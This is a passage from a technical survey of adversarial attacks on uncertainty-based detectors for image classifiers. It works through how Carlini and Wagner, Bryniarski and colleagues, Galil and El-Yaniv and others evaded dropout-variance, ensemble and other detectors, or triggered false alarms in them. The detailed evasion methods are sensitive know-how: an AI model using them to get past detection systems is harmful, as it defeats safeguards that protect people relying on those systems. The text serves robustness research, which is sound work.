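| 10 | 20 and 0 | 1.000 and 0.500 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 11 | 21 and 1 | 1.000 and 0.731 | 0.036 | −0.053 |
| 12 | 22 and 2 | 1.000 and 0.881 | 0.007 | −0.013 |

At an average lead of 2, the two runs give conflicting answers, each with near certainty. The variance is almost at its maximum, but the slope is so small that gradient descent can barely reduce it. At an average lead of 10, the slope is nearly 400 times steeper. A value of $c$ large enough to make progress at a lead of 2 would make the distortion term negligible at a lead of 10. Multiplying by the largest logit, as $G$ does, rescales these slopes but doesn't even them out.

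The function also allows only a small margin. Once the target class has the largest logit, the extra class can trail it by at most $\tau$ times that logit, because variance can't fall below zero. With a threshold of 0.02 and a largest logit of 15, the gap is at most 0.3. The attacker can't use a large confidence margin to push the variance well below the threshold, and an example that barely passes may fail the next time, when dropout switches off different units. This may have contributed to the failure, although Carlini and Wagner mention only the problem of scale.

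### Fooling many networks at once

They then gave up on putting the detector into the objective. If every dropout run gives nearly the same answer, the variance is automatically small, so the attacker can aim for an answer on which all the runs agree. Carlini and Wagner sampled $K$ dropout patterns and kept them fixed, which gave $K$ ordinary, deterministic networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$. For each one they wrote down the usual loss for the target class $t$, and they added the losses together:

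$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The rest of the attack stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner describe $\ell'$ as an average, although the formula is a sum; dividing by $K$ would only rescale $c$.

Each term is a difference between logits, so its slope doesn't vanish when a network is confident. In the made-up example, when the leads are 12 and −8, raising the second lead by one unit reduces that network's loss by exactly one but hardly changes the variance. Because each term has a floor at $-\kappa$, a network stops contributing to the gradient once the target leads by $\kappa$ in it, and the search works only on the remaining networks. The floor also keeps a very large lead in one network from making up for a wrong answer in another.

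### Why agreement on a label isn't enough

With $\kappa = 0$, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the target class is at least level with the others in every network, but the variance can still be too high at that point. In the table, leads of 20 and 0 give a variance of 0.125, and leads of 21 and 1, where both runs predict the wrong class, give 0.036. A detector with a threshold of 0.02 rejects the example in both cases but accepts it once the leads are 22 and 2.

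The margin needed for any number of networks follows from a short calculation. Let $\delta$ be the largest probability that any of the networks leaves for classes other than the target, and let $e_t$ be the prediction that gives the target a probability of 1. The variance is the mean squared distance of the predictions $p_j$ from their own average $\bar p$, and no other point has a smaller mean squared distance, so

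$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|p_j - \bar p\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|p_j - e_t\|_2^2 \;\le\; 2\delta^2$$

The last step holds because the target's probability is at most $\delta$ below 1, and the other probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. So $U$ stays at or below 0.02 whenever $\delta$ is at most 0.1. With ten classes, a margin of $\kappa$ over every other class gives $\delta \le 9/(9+e^{\kappa})$, which is 0.1 when $e^{\kappa} = 81$. A margin of about 4.4 in every network is therefore enough to pass, and a smaller one often is too.

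The guarantee covers only the $K$ networks the attacker sampled, and the detector samples new ones. If 29 of 30 runs assign probability 1 to the target class and the other assigns probability 1 to the correct class, the variance is 0.064, three times the threshold. For such an example to pass 98% of the time, no more than about one dropout network in 1,500 can assign probability 1 to the correct class. The attack therefore works only if an example that fools the attacker's networks also fools nearly all the others.

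### How much distortion it took

The attack succeeded 98% of the time. On average, the adversarial examples had *lower* uncertainty than the natural images Carlini and Wagner started from. The average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10.

The distortion on CIFAR-10 grew fivefold but remained small because it started from a tiny value. If the attack spread its changes evenly, a distortion of 3.68 would alter each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by 13% of the range from black to white. A distortion of 1.1 would alter each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 2% of its range. Carlini and Wagner found that the changes to the CIFAR-10 images were still imperceptible. On MNIST, the changes were close to the point where people start to notice them.

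They described the dropout detector as the only one of the ten defenses that they had not completely broken. Their attack succeeded 98% of the time, so this can only refer to the extra distortion it needed. They also called 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the defenses required, which conflicts with their own figure of 3.81 for Feinman and colleagues' density score on MNIST. The density score did not hinder the attack on CIFAR-10, however, so dropout was the only defense that substantially raised the required distortion on both datasets.

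How much this helps a defender depends on what limits the attacker. Dropout gave no protection on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may make any change that people won't notice. Under a strict limit on distortion, a fivefold increase rules out many attacks, though a better attack might succeed with less distortion. Carlini and Wagner attacked the density score and the dropout variance separately, and did not test the logistic regression that Feinman and colleagues had used to combine them. They released their code under an open license on a page titled *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

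### Attackers who don't have the trained network

To test a limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different parts of the training data. They ran the new attack on one network, and 90% of the resulting examples transferred to the other. When they allowed an average distortion of 4.23, 15% more than before, 98% transferred.

In the same study, examples made for a single substitute network also transferred 98% of the time to an ordinary MNIST classifier with no detector, but their average distortion was 5.1, more than the attacker needed against the dropout detector. The likely reason is that the attack on the classifier with no detector used a worse method. An image that fools many random versions of a network relies less on the peculiarities of any one of them, so it is also more likely to fool a network with different weights. Dropout therefore seems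 to add little difficulty for an attacker who would have to rely on transfer anyway.

Carlini and Wagner similarly argued that randomness makes attacking a network about as hard as making examples that transfer, and that a randomized detector might succeed if someone found a way to eliminate transfer. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) describes attacks on randomized defenses in much the same way. It treats the defense as an ensemble with an enormous number of members, where the attacker sees some members and needs examples that transfer to the others.

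### Expectation over transformation

In slides for a talk on their study, Carlini and Wagner summed up the dropout attack as replacing the loss $L(x')$ with the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L(x')]$. Researchers were developing the same idea at about that time for a different purpose. An adversarial image often stops working when someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of angle, lighting and noise in the search. They called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). For a distribution $T$ of transformations, it looks for

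$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(t \mid r(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(r(x'), r(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is a random transformation, $t$ is the target class, $d$ measures the visible difference between the transformed images, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the method draws some transformations at every gradient step and averages over them.

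They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each one under 1,000 random rotations, rescalings and other changes. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class for 96.4% of these versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell, and the classifier called it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image. The increase in distortion under dropout fits this pattern, since the attack has to work across random sets of missing units, much as the turtle had to work across random viewpoints.

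Carlini and Wagner sampled their $K$ networks once, whereas EOT keeps drawing new transformations. A fixed sample is simpler, but the search can overfit to it and find an image that fools those $K$ networks and few others. Such overfitting occurred with a defense that randomly resizes each image and pads it with a border of random width, which allows about 12,500 combinations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the contest in which this defense came second of 107. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, and the classifier was still 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack on a larger range as computationally impossible.

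Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran EOT against the same defense and reduced its accuracy to 0.0% without changing any pixel by more than 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong answer in all ten runs. An attack on a variance detector must be similarly consistent, since a single run with a different answer can be enough for the detector to reject an example.

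Athalye and colleagues also attacked stochastic activation pruning, a method similar to dropout that is more likely to keep units with large activations. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used one gradient step and one random pruning pattern. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and summed the gradients from ten new patterns at each step. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% under the same limit of 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

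Averaging gradients also helps when attacking Bayesian neural networks. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) re-examined a Bayesian network trained on adversarial examples. Its designers had reported that it resisted attacks better than an ordinary network, but their attack used only one random draw of the weights per step. Averaging the gradient over several draws at each step reduced the network's accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% under one distortion limit and from 21.1% to 8.6% under a limit twice as large. An ordinary network trained on adversarial examples scored 30.6% and 10.8%, so the Bayesian network's apparent advantage disappeared. Running the original attack for longer did not make it more successful.

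### Average loss, or loss of the average?

"Averaging over the randomness" can mean two different things. Write $p_j(t)$ for the probability that network $j$ gives to class $t$. An attacker can average the probabilities and then compute the loss, or compute a loss for each network and average those. Jensen's inequality, which applies here because the negative logarithm is a convex function, gives

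$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j p_j(t)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_j -\log p_j(t)$$

The left side is the loss of the average prediction, and the right side is the average loss. They are equal only when all the networks give class $t$ the same probability.

To get a chosen wrong class past a detector based on dropout variance, Carlini and Wagner minimized the average of the networks' losses for that class. For the same average prediction, this average loss is higher when the networks disagree, so minimizing it also reduces the disagreement. For example, take the loss to be the negative logarithm of the target probability, and compare an image that gets target probabilities of 0.99 and 0.41 from two networks with one that gets 0.70 from both. The average prediction is 0.70 for each image, so the loss of the average is 0.36 for both. The average loss, however, is 0.45 for the first image and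 0.36 for the second. With two classes, the dropout variance is 0.17 for the first image and zero for the second. Carlini and Wagner used logit margins instead of logarithms.

The average loss can also be easier to minimize. One of the teams in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* compared the two objectives when attacking several networks at once, and the average loss produced the target class more often for the same number of steps. The team pointed out that the average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the average, and that it has a separate term for each network, whereas the loss of the average combines the networks inside a single logarithm. A network that gives the target a probability of only 0.001 therefore gets almost the largest possible share of the gradient under the average loss, but a share close to zero under the loss of the average, since raising so small a probability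 barely changes the average.

An attacker who will accept any wrong class tries to make the loss for the right class large. The average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the average prediction, so making the first large doesn't guarantee that the second is large. Suppose three networks give the right class probabilities of 0.000001, 0.9 and 0.9 on one image. The average loss is 4.7, almost all of it from the first network, but the average prediction still gives the right class 0.6. If all three give the right class 0.2 on another image, the average loss is only 1.6, even though the average prediction is wrong. Maximizing the average loss can therefore lead to an image that the classifier gets right. The loss of the average prediction ranks the two images correctly, at 0.5 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

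Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) emphasized this difference in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They studied smoothed classifiers, which add random noise to many copies of an image and return the most common answer. They argued that using the average loss yields an example that keeps fooling the underlying network under added noise, whereas using the loss of the average attacks the smoothed classifier itself. They recommended the loss of the average and noted that earlier attacks with the average loss had been ineffective. Feng and colleagues gave the same advice for Bayesian neural networks, calling the average of the gradients the weaker attack when the loss is convex. Both groups were trying to change the classifier's averaged answer. An example that keeps working under noise was not their goal, but an attacker needs one to get past a variance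 detector.

EOT can refer to more than one objective. The original version averaged the logarithm of the target's probability and so minimized the average loss. For randomized classifiers, Athalye and colleagues wrote the method as an expectation of the classifier's output. Averaging gradients gives the correct gradient of the average loss in the first case and of the expected output in the second.

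Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much the choice of objective can matter. Their defense applied random transformations to photographs of ten classes and averaged the resulting probabilities, and their attack counted any wrong answer as a success. Of the four objectives they compared, the average loss was the weakest, followed by the loss of the average probability. The two strongest averaged the logits, which they attributed to less random variation in the gradients. A standard EOT attack reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while their full attack reduced it to 6%. The new objective accounted for only part of this improvement. Accuracy was 51% when they removed the attack's momentum method, which carries over some of the direction of earlier steps, and 23% with momentum alone. On CIFAR-10, the full attack was only slightly better than standard EOT, reducing accuracy to 30% instead of 34%.

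However, averaging the logits can be a poor choice against a variance detector. If the target class leads by 22 in one dropout run and trails by 8 in another, its average lead is still 7, but the dropout variance is almost 0.5, close to the maximum for two classes. Someone who tested a detector with this attack could easily mistake it for a strong one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concluded, after breaking another randomized defense, that EOT is insufficient unless the attacker also adapts the objective.

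## How can an attacker change the answer and lower the uncertainty at the same time?

To beat an uncertainty detector, an attacker needs an altered image $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') = t, \qquad U(x') \le \tau$$

An attack succeeds if the image stays within the distortion limit $\epsilon$, the model assigns it to a wrong class $t$, and the model's uncertainty $U$ doesn't exceed the detector's threshold $\tau$. The distortion limit is easy to satisfy because PGD can move the image back inside it after every step. Without a detector, the only other condition is the wrong class, which the attacker can turn into a loss and minimize. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, pointed out that this no longer works with a detector, because gradient descent minimizes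 a single quantity and the attacker now has two difficult conditions to meet.

Carlini and Wagner evaded detection based on dropout uncertainty by fooling many dropout networks at once. Their method only works against detectors that sample several networks, but other attacks work against any uncertainty measure with a usable gradient.

### Adding the two losses

The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum,

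$$\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda\, U(x')$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that falls as the model comes to favor class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The trouble is that the sum can fall while one of its terms rises. The search may push the uncertainty far below the threshold while the model still gives the right answer. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attacker has spent some of the allowed distortion on a goal that was already met.

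In an image with only two pixels, the loss might have the gradient $a = (2, 0)$ at the current point, and the uncertainty might have the gradient $b = (-4, 3)$. Their dot product, $-8$, is negative, so following either gradient downhill raises the other quantity. The table shows roughly how much each quantity changes when the attacker moves by $-0.1$ times the direction in the second column.

| Method | Direction | Change in loss | Change in uncertainty |
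|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 1$ | (−2, 3) | +0.40 | −1.70 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (1.6, 0.3) | −0.32 | +0.55 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.4$ | (0.4, 1.2) | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Loss only | (2, 0) | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Uncertainty only | (−4, 3) | +0.80 | −2.50 |
| Loss, conflict removed | (0.72, 0.96) | −0.14 | 0 |
| Uncertainty, conflict removed | (0, 3) | 0 | −0.90 |

With a weighted sum, both quantities fall only if $\lambda$ is between 0.32 and 0.5. If the uncertainty's gradient were 100 times smaller elsewhere along the path, $\lambda$ would have to be between 32 and 50 there. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout variance failed because of this problem of scale. Bryniarski and colleagues note that the attacker may have to keep retuning $\lambda$ during the search for a single example.

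### Working on one goal at a time

They proposed two attacks that don't need $\lambda$. The selective attack follows the gradient of the loss until the model predicts the target class, then follows the gradient of the detector's score. If that changes the prediction back, the attack returns to the loss. It never works on a condition that the image already meets, but it can go back and forth between the two. In the example, a step on the loss lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next step, on the uncertainty, raises the loss by 0.80.

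Orthogonal projected gradient descent prevents this by removing from each step the part that affects the other goal. Each step is $x_{k+1} = \Pi(x_k - \alpha\, d_k)$, where $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the distortion limit and

$$d_k = \begin{cases} \nabla \mathcal{L} - \dfrac{\nabla \mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla U}{\|\nabla U\|^2}\,\nabla U & \text{if } f(x_k) \neq t \\[2ex] \nabla U - \dfrac{\nabla U\cdot\nabla \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2}\,\nabla \mathcal{L} & \text{if } f(x_k) = t \end{cases}$$

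In the example, subtracting the part of $a$ along $b$ leaves $(2, 0) + 0.32 \times (-4, 3) = (0.72, 0.96)$, which is perpendicular to $b$. A small step in this direction lowers the loss and leaves the uncertainty almost unchanged. The loss falls more slowly than with its full gradient, but the next step doesn't undo that progress.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four previously unbroken detectors. The honeypot defense plants patterns in the classifier during training, so that attacks move toward them and leave a recognizable trace. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's inner activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's prediction with that of a twin network that receives a transformed version of the image. A detector based on steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, checks for unusual differences between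 neighboring pixels. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded when the detector rejected 5% of natural images. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

| Detector | Designers' own test | Selective, limit 0.01 | Orthogonal, limit 0.01 | Orthogonal, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% | 100% |
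| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

Even with the detectors set to reject half of all natural images, the orthogonal attack succeeded between 16% and 93% of the time at the tighter limit. But removing the conflict did not always help. Against Dense Layer Analysis at that limit, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one.

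None of the four detectors measures uncertainty the way dropout or a Bayesian posterior does. The closest is the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which checks whether two predictions disagree. The attack also needs a usable gradient from the detector. For the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues had to replace a counting step with a smooth approximation and train a small neural network in place of the original classifier. Dropout variance has a gradient, but it can be close to zero, and removing the conflicting part of a step doesn't make that gradient any larger.

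### When the goals stop conflicting

How much the two goals conflict depends on how far the attack has progressed. With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on the average probability $p$ of the wrong class. Its slope, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, is positive while $p$ is below 0.5 and negative above it, so making the wrong class more probable raises the entropy until the answer changes and lowers it after that. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two stages for the variance of sampled predictions.

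The orthogonal attack would fail in this case. While the answer is still right, the gradients of the loss and the entropy point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the conflicting part leaves no step at all. The selective attack would keep going until it reached the wrong class, after which every step that lowers the entropy also makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. A weighted sum works if $\lambda$ is small enough. With $-\log p$ as the loss and $\lambda = 5$, the search stalls when the wrong class has a probability of about 0.08, but with $\lambda = 3$ it reaches the wrong class. With more than two classes the gradients are rarely exact opposites, but Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack to new detectors without thinking about how those detectors work.

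Even an ordinary attack can lower the uncertainty once it has pushed the input past the decision boundary, as Feinman and colleagues' longer BIM attack did. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong attacks, including PGD, on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. With distortion limited to 1/255, both accuracy and predictive entropy fell on most of the 16 datasets.

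An attacker can also aim for a confident mistake from the start. If the average prediction $\bar p$ gives the target class a probability of at least 0.99, the dropout variance can't exceed $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$, just below Carlini and Wagner's threshold of 0.02. But pushing the probability this high may take more distortion than is needed to evade the detector.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalized this idea. The attacker chooses a distribution $\pi_A$ over the answers and changes the input to bring the model's average prediction $\bar p$ as close to $\pi_A$ as possible, by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \bar p)$. If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong class, the result is a confident error. If it spreads the probability evenly, the result is high uncertainty.

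For this objective, the gradient divides one average over the posterior by another, and a small sample of networks gives a biased estimate of the ratio. If half the networks give a class a probability of 0.1 and the rest give it 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the correct factor is $1/0.2 = 5$. Drawing one network at a time and averaging the factors $1/0.1$ and $1/0.3$ gives 6.7. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes. Their attack only needs samples from the model, so it works even when the posterior has no known formula.

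### Making low uncertainty a condition

Grosse and her colleagues treated both goals as conditions the attack had to meet. They used Gaussian process classifiers, which predict an input's class from its similarity to the training examples and give higher variance to inputs far from all of them.

*How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) had earlier tested this variance as a detector. The study rejected inputs outside the range that covered 95% of natural test inputs, and applied the same rule to the classifier's average output. This worked well on spam emails for most attacks, gave mixed results on telling 1s from 9s, and did badly on telling 3s from 8s and on malware in PDF files, though most of the altered PDF files didn't fool the classifier. Examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fooled the classifiers most often and were hard to detect, even though the attack took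 no account of the detector.

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, then designed an attack that did. They called the results high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples and looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{uncertainty}(x)$$

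Here "confidence" means confidence in the wrong class. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's threshold, because the model is no more uncertain about the altered input than about the original. Any detector that accepts the original and rejects only inputs with high uncertainty will also accept the altered input.

Solving such a problem directly on a Bayesian neural network is hard because its uncertainty can change abruptly between similar inputs. Grosse and colleagues solved it on a Gaussian process, which is smoother, and then tested whether the examples transferred. They used five two-class tasks: spam, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images.

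They reported a success rate of 100% on the Gaussian process, although the confidence often ended around 0.948, just short of the required 0.95. To measure how much distortion the uncertainty condition added, they ran the attack again without it. The average distortion per feature fell from 0.008 to 0.006 on spam and from 0.030 to 0.029 on 3s and 8s. It stayed at 0.053 on 1s and 9s, and they observed no difference on the clothing tasks. Except on spam, lowering the uncertainty added almost no distortion to an attack that already had to produce a confident error.

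Grosse and colleagues gave the HCLU examples to a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. On natural data, by contrast, high uncertainty occurred mostly on mistakes. They concluded that different Bayesian models learn similar features for judging uncertainty, and that their uncertainty measures can't serve as a defense.

Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. They showed how confidence and uncertainty were distributed but didn't set a threshold on the Bayesian network, so it is unclear how many examples a detector would have accepted. They compared their examples with ones transferred from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which left clearer signs of uncertainty. But they set that attack's margin $\kappa$ to only 0.7, which makes the wrong class about twice as probable as the right one, whereas a confidence of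 0.95 makes it 19 times as probable. Part of the difference in uncertainty may therefore come from confidence alone. The tasks were also small. They optimized the Gaussian process on just 750 examples because it scales badly, and with two classes the attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for.

### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

A detector that relies on disagreement within an ensemble misses any example that all the members confidently misclassify in the same way. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so one that fools some members is more likely to fool the rest than if their mistakes were independent. An attacker with access to every member can also attack them all at once.

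He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, changed the answer of an ensemble designed to disagree on adversarial examples, while also lowering its uncertainty. Abbasi and Gagné had built the ensemble from one general network for all ten MNIST digits and a pair of specialist networks for each digit. One specialist in each pair handled the digits that the FGSM attack most often turned that digit into, and the other handled the rest. They expected that no attack could fool every network at once, so a low share of votes for the winning digit would reveal an adversarial example.

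For any digit, the general network and one specialist from each pair can vote for it, which makes 11 networks. He and colleagues attacked all 11 at once by adding up their losses for a random target digit. The attack succeeded on every image, and all 11 networks voted for the wrong digit, so the ensemble had the highest possible confidence. The average L2 distortion was 2.50, which is 81.2% more than for a single network. When the target was a digit that FGSM often produced, the average was only 1.86, even though the specialists were meant to help with those mistakes.

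Feature squeezing also relies on disagreement, but uses a single network. It classifies the original image, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if any two of the predictions differ too much. He and colleagues ran the search on the original and smoothed versions together and kept only results that the full detector accepted. This again worked on every image. On CIFAR-10, the three predictions differed less for the adversarial examples (0.168 on average) than for natural images (0.225). The distortion rose from 0.214 without the defense to 0.601, which was still very small. On MNIST it rose from 1.38 to 4.76, a considerable increase.

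They also combined three unrelated detectors for CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Two were neural networks trained to recognize altered images, one from the pixels and one from the classifier's inner layers. The third was Feinman and colleagues' density score. To attack the combination, He and colleagues gave the classifier an extra "adversarial" class whose score depended on whichever detector gave the strongest sign of an attack. The same construction had failed against dropout variance, but it worked here and raised the distortion only from 0.11 to 0.18.

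Combining the detectors added so little partly because examples made to evade one often evaded another. Examples made to evade only the pixel-based detector also evaded the density score 96% of the time, and those made to evade the inner-layer detector did so 92% of the time. Examples made to evade the density score, however, evaded the other two detectors only 21% and 18% of the time. The detectors were therefore not interchangeable, but an attacker who targeted all three could still find small changes that evaded them.

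### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

An attacker can sometimes exploit errors the classifier already makes on natural images. A system that rejects uncertain inputs relies on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked this confidence ranking without changing any predicted labels. They called the method Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE).

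ACE computes the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted class. It then shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ to lower that confidence if the prediction is right, or to raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the shift changes the predicted class, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the class, it leaves the image unchanged. The method is easy to run and doesn't change the accuracy, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would see nothing unusual. But the attacker has to know the correct class of each image or have another model that predicts it well.

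Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by letting the system answer only its most confident share of the images, computing the error rate among those answers, and averaging over every possible share. If the system chose at random which images to answer, this average would equal its ordinary error rate, so a value above that rate means the confidence score does worse than chance. The table shows results on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attacker could see the model's predicted labels but not its inner workings, and took gradients from substitute networks.

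| Model and confidence score | Ordinary error rate | Average error, no attack | Average error, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | Average error, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout runs | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
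| Five ResNet50s, similar substitutes | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
| Five ResNet50s, different substitutes | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

The single ResNet50 did worst, probably because the substitutes were ten other ResNet50s. Dropout and the ensemble were somewhat more robust than single networks. With dropout, the confidence score never did worse than chance in these tests, though at the larger $\epsilon$ it was hardly better. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNet-B0, nearly all of the 20% of answers the network was most confident in were wrong at $\epsilon = 0.005$.

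Attacking the softmax score often worked better than attacking the uncertainty measure directly. Galil and El-Yaniv compared lowering or raising the entropy over many dropout runs with attacking the softmax score of one run with dropout off. The softmax attack did significantly more damage at the larger values of $\epsilon$. They saw a similar effect on SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that determines whether it answers. One version trained on CIFAR-10 was wrong on 0.67% of the images it answered. Attacking the extra output raised this to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax score raised it to 8.29%. A defender who tests only attacks on the detector's own score may therefore underestimate the danger.

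Ledda and colleagues removed the need for true labels by lowering the uncertainty of every input. Their stabilizing attack raises the probability of the class the model already predicts. It doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, so it avoids the initial rise in variance. They found it better at lowering uncertainty than attacks that also had to change the answer. It is useful against a system that uses uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs.

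*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether predictive entropy could separate 8,000 CIFAR-10 images from 800 images of classes the networks had never seen. All six networks had been trained on adversarial examples. The attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. On five networks, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. On the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so an unfamiliar image usually had lower entropy than a familiar one.

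### Raising the uncertainty to cause false alarms

An attacker may also want to raise uncertainty so that a detector rejects ordinary inputs. Rejected inputs usually go to a person or a slower system, and enough of them can overwhelm either one. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient's data. They call raising uncertainty an attack on a system's availability and lowering it an attack on its integrity.

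To raise the uncertainty, the 2024 study pushed the prediction toward equal probabilities for all $C$ classes by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log F(x')_k$$

Causing a false alarm is easier than causing an error that the detector accepts. If an attacker gradually changes a natural image into any adversarial example, the right class and a wrong one must at some point tie for first place. Neither can then have a probability above 0.5, so the predictive entropy is at least $\log 2$, or 0.693, and a detector with a lower threshold will reject the image. Causing a false alarm therefore never takes more distortion than causing an error. The attacker can stop at the boundary, whereas evading the detector requires going beyond it.

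The 2024 study measured how far an attacker could raise and lower the entropy of a network's prediction for each image. It tested 23 networks trained on adversarial examples, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Excluding one network on which gradient attacks are unreliable, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy was 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, out of a maximum of 2.30, and 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, out of a maximum of 6.91. For three of the ImageNet networks, raising the entropy moved many images to around 5.2, equivalent to a choice among 180 equally likely classes.

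Ledda and colleagues argue that training on adversarial examples makes uncertainty harder to manipulate, because it keeps images away from decision boundaries and makes the network less confident in general. They report that the attacks completely break undefended networks but not adversarially trained ones. But Galil and El-Yaniv found that this training gave no significant protection against ACE, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that attacks aimed at entropy exposed weaknesses in a network that seemed robust to standard attacks.

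The uncertainty of Bayesian models can be manipulated in the same way. Arce and colleagues raised a model's predictive entropy on MNIST digits, which it had been trained to classify, and lowered it on notMNIST images, which show letters and belong to none of the model's classes.

False alarms can also help an attacker who wants to get errors through. If a detector already rejects some natural inputs by mistake, and the attacker alters an equal number of others so that they are rejected too, reviewers have twice as many false alarms to check. Raising the uncertainty threshold would reduce that number, but the detector would then accept more uncertain inputs, including adversarial examples it used to catch. The attacker must submit many inputs or be able to alter other people's.

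The owner of a model can produce unwarranted uncertainty without altering any inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how an owner could train a model to be unsure about a chosen group of inputs while still labeling them correctly. The owner could then cite the low confidence as a reason to turn away the people those inputs describe, and an audit that checked only accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

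## Would more accurate Bayesian inference solve the problem?

Monte Carlo dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian posterior, so its failures may not extend to Bayesian uncertainty in general. A model with the true posterior might have high uncertainty on every adversarial example. Smith and Gal hoped so, and in a second paper from the same year they tried to prove it for an idealized model.

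### A proof about idealized models

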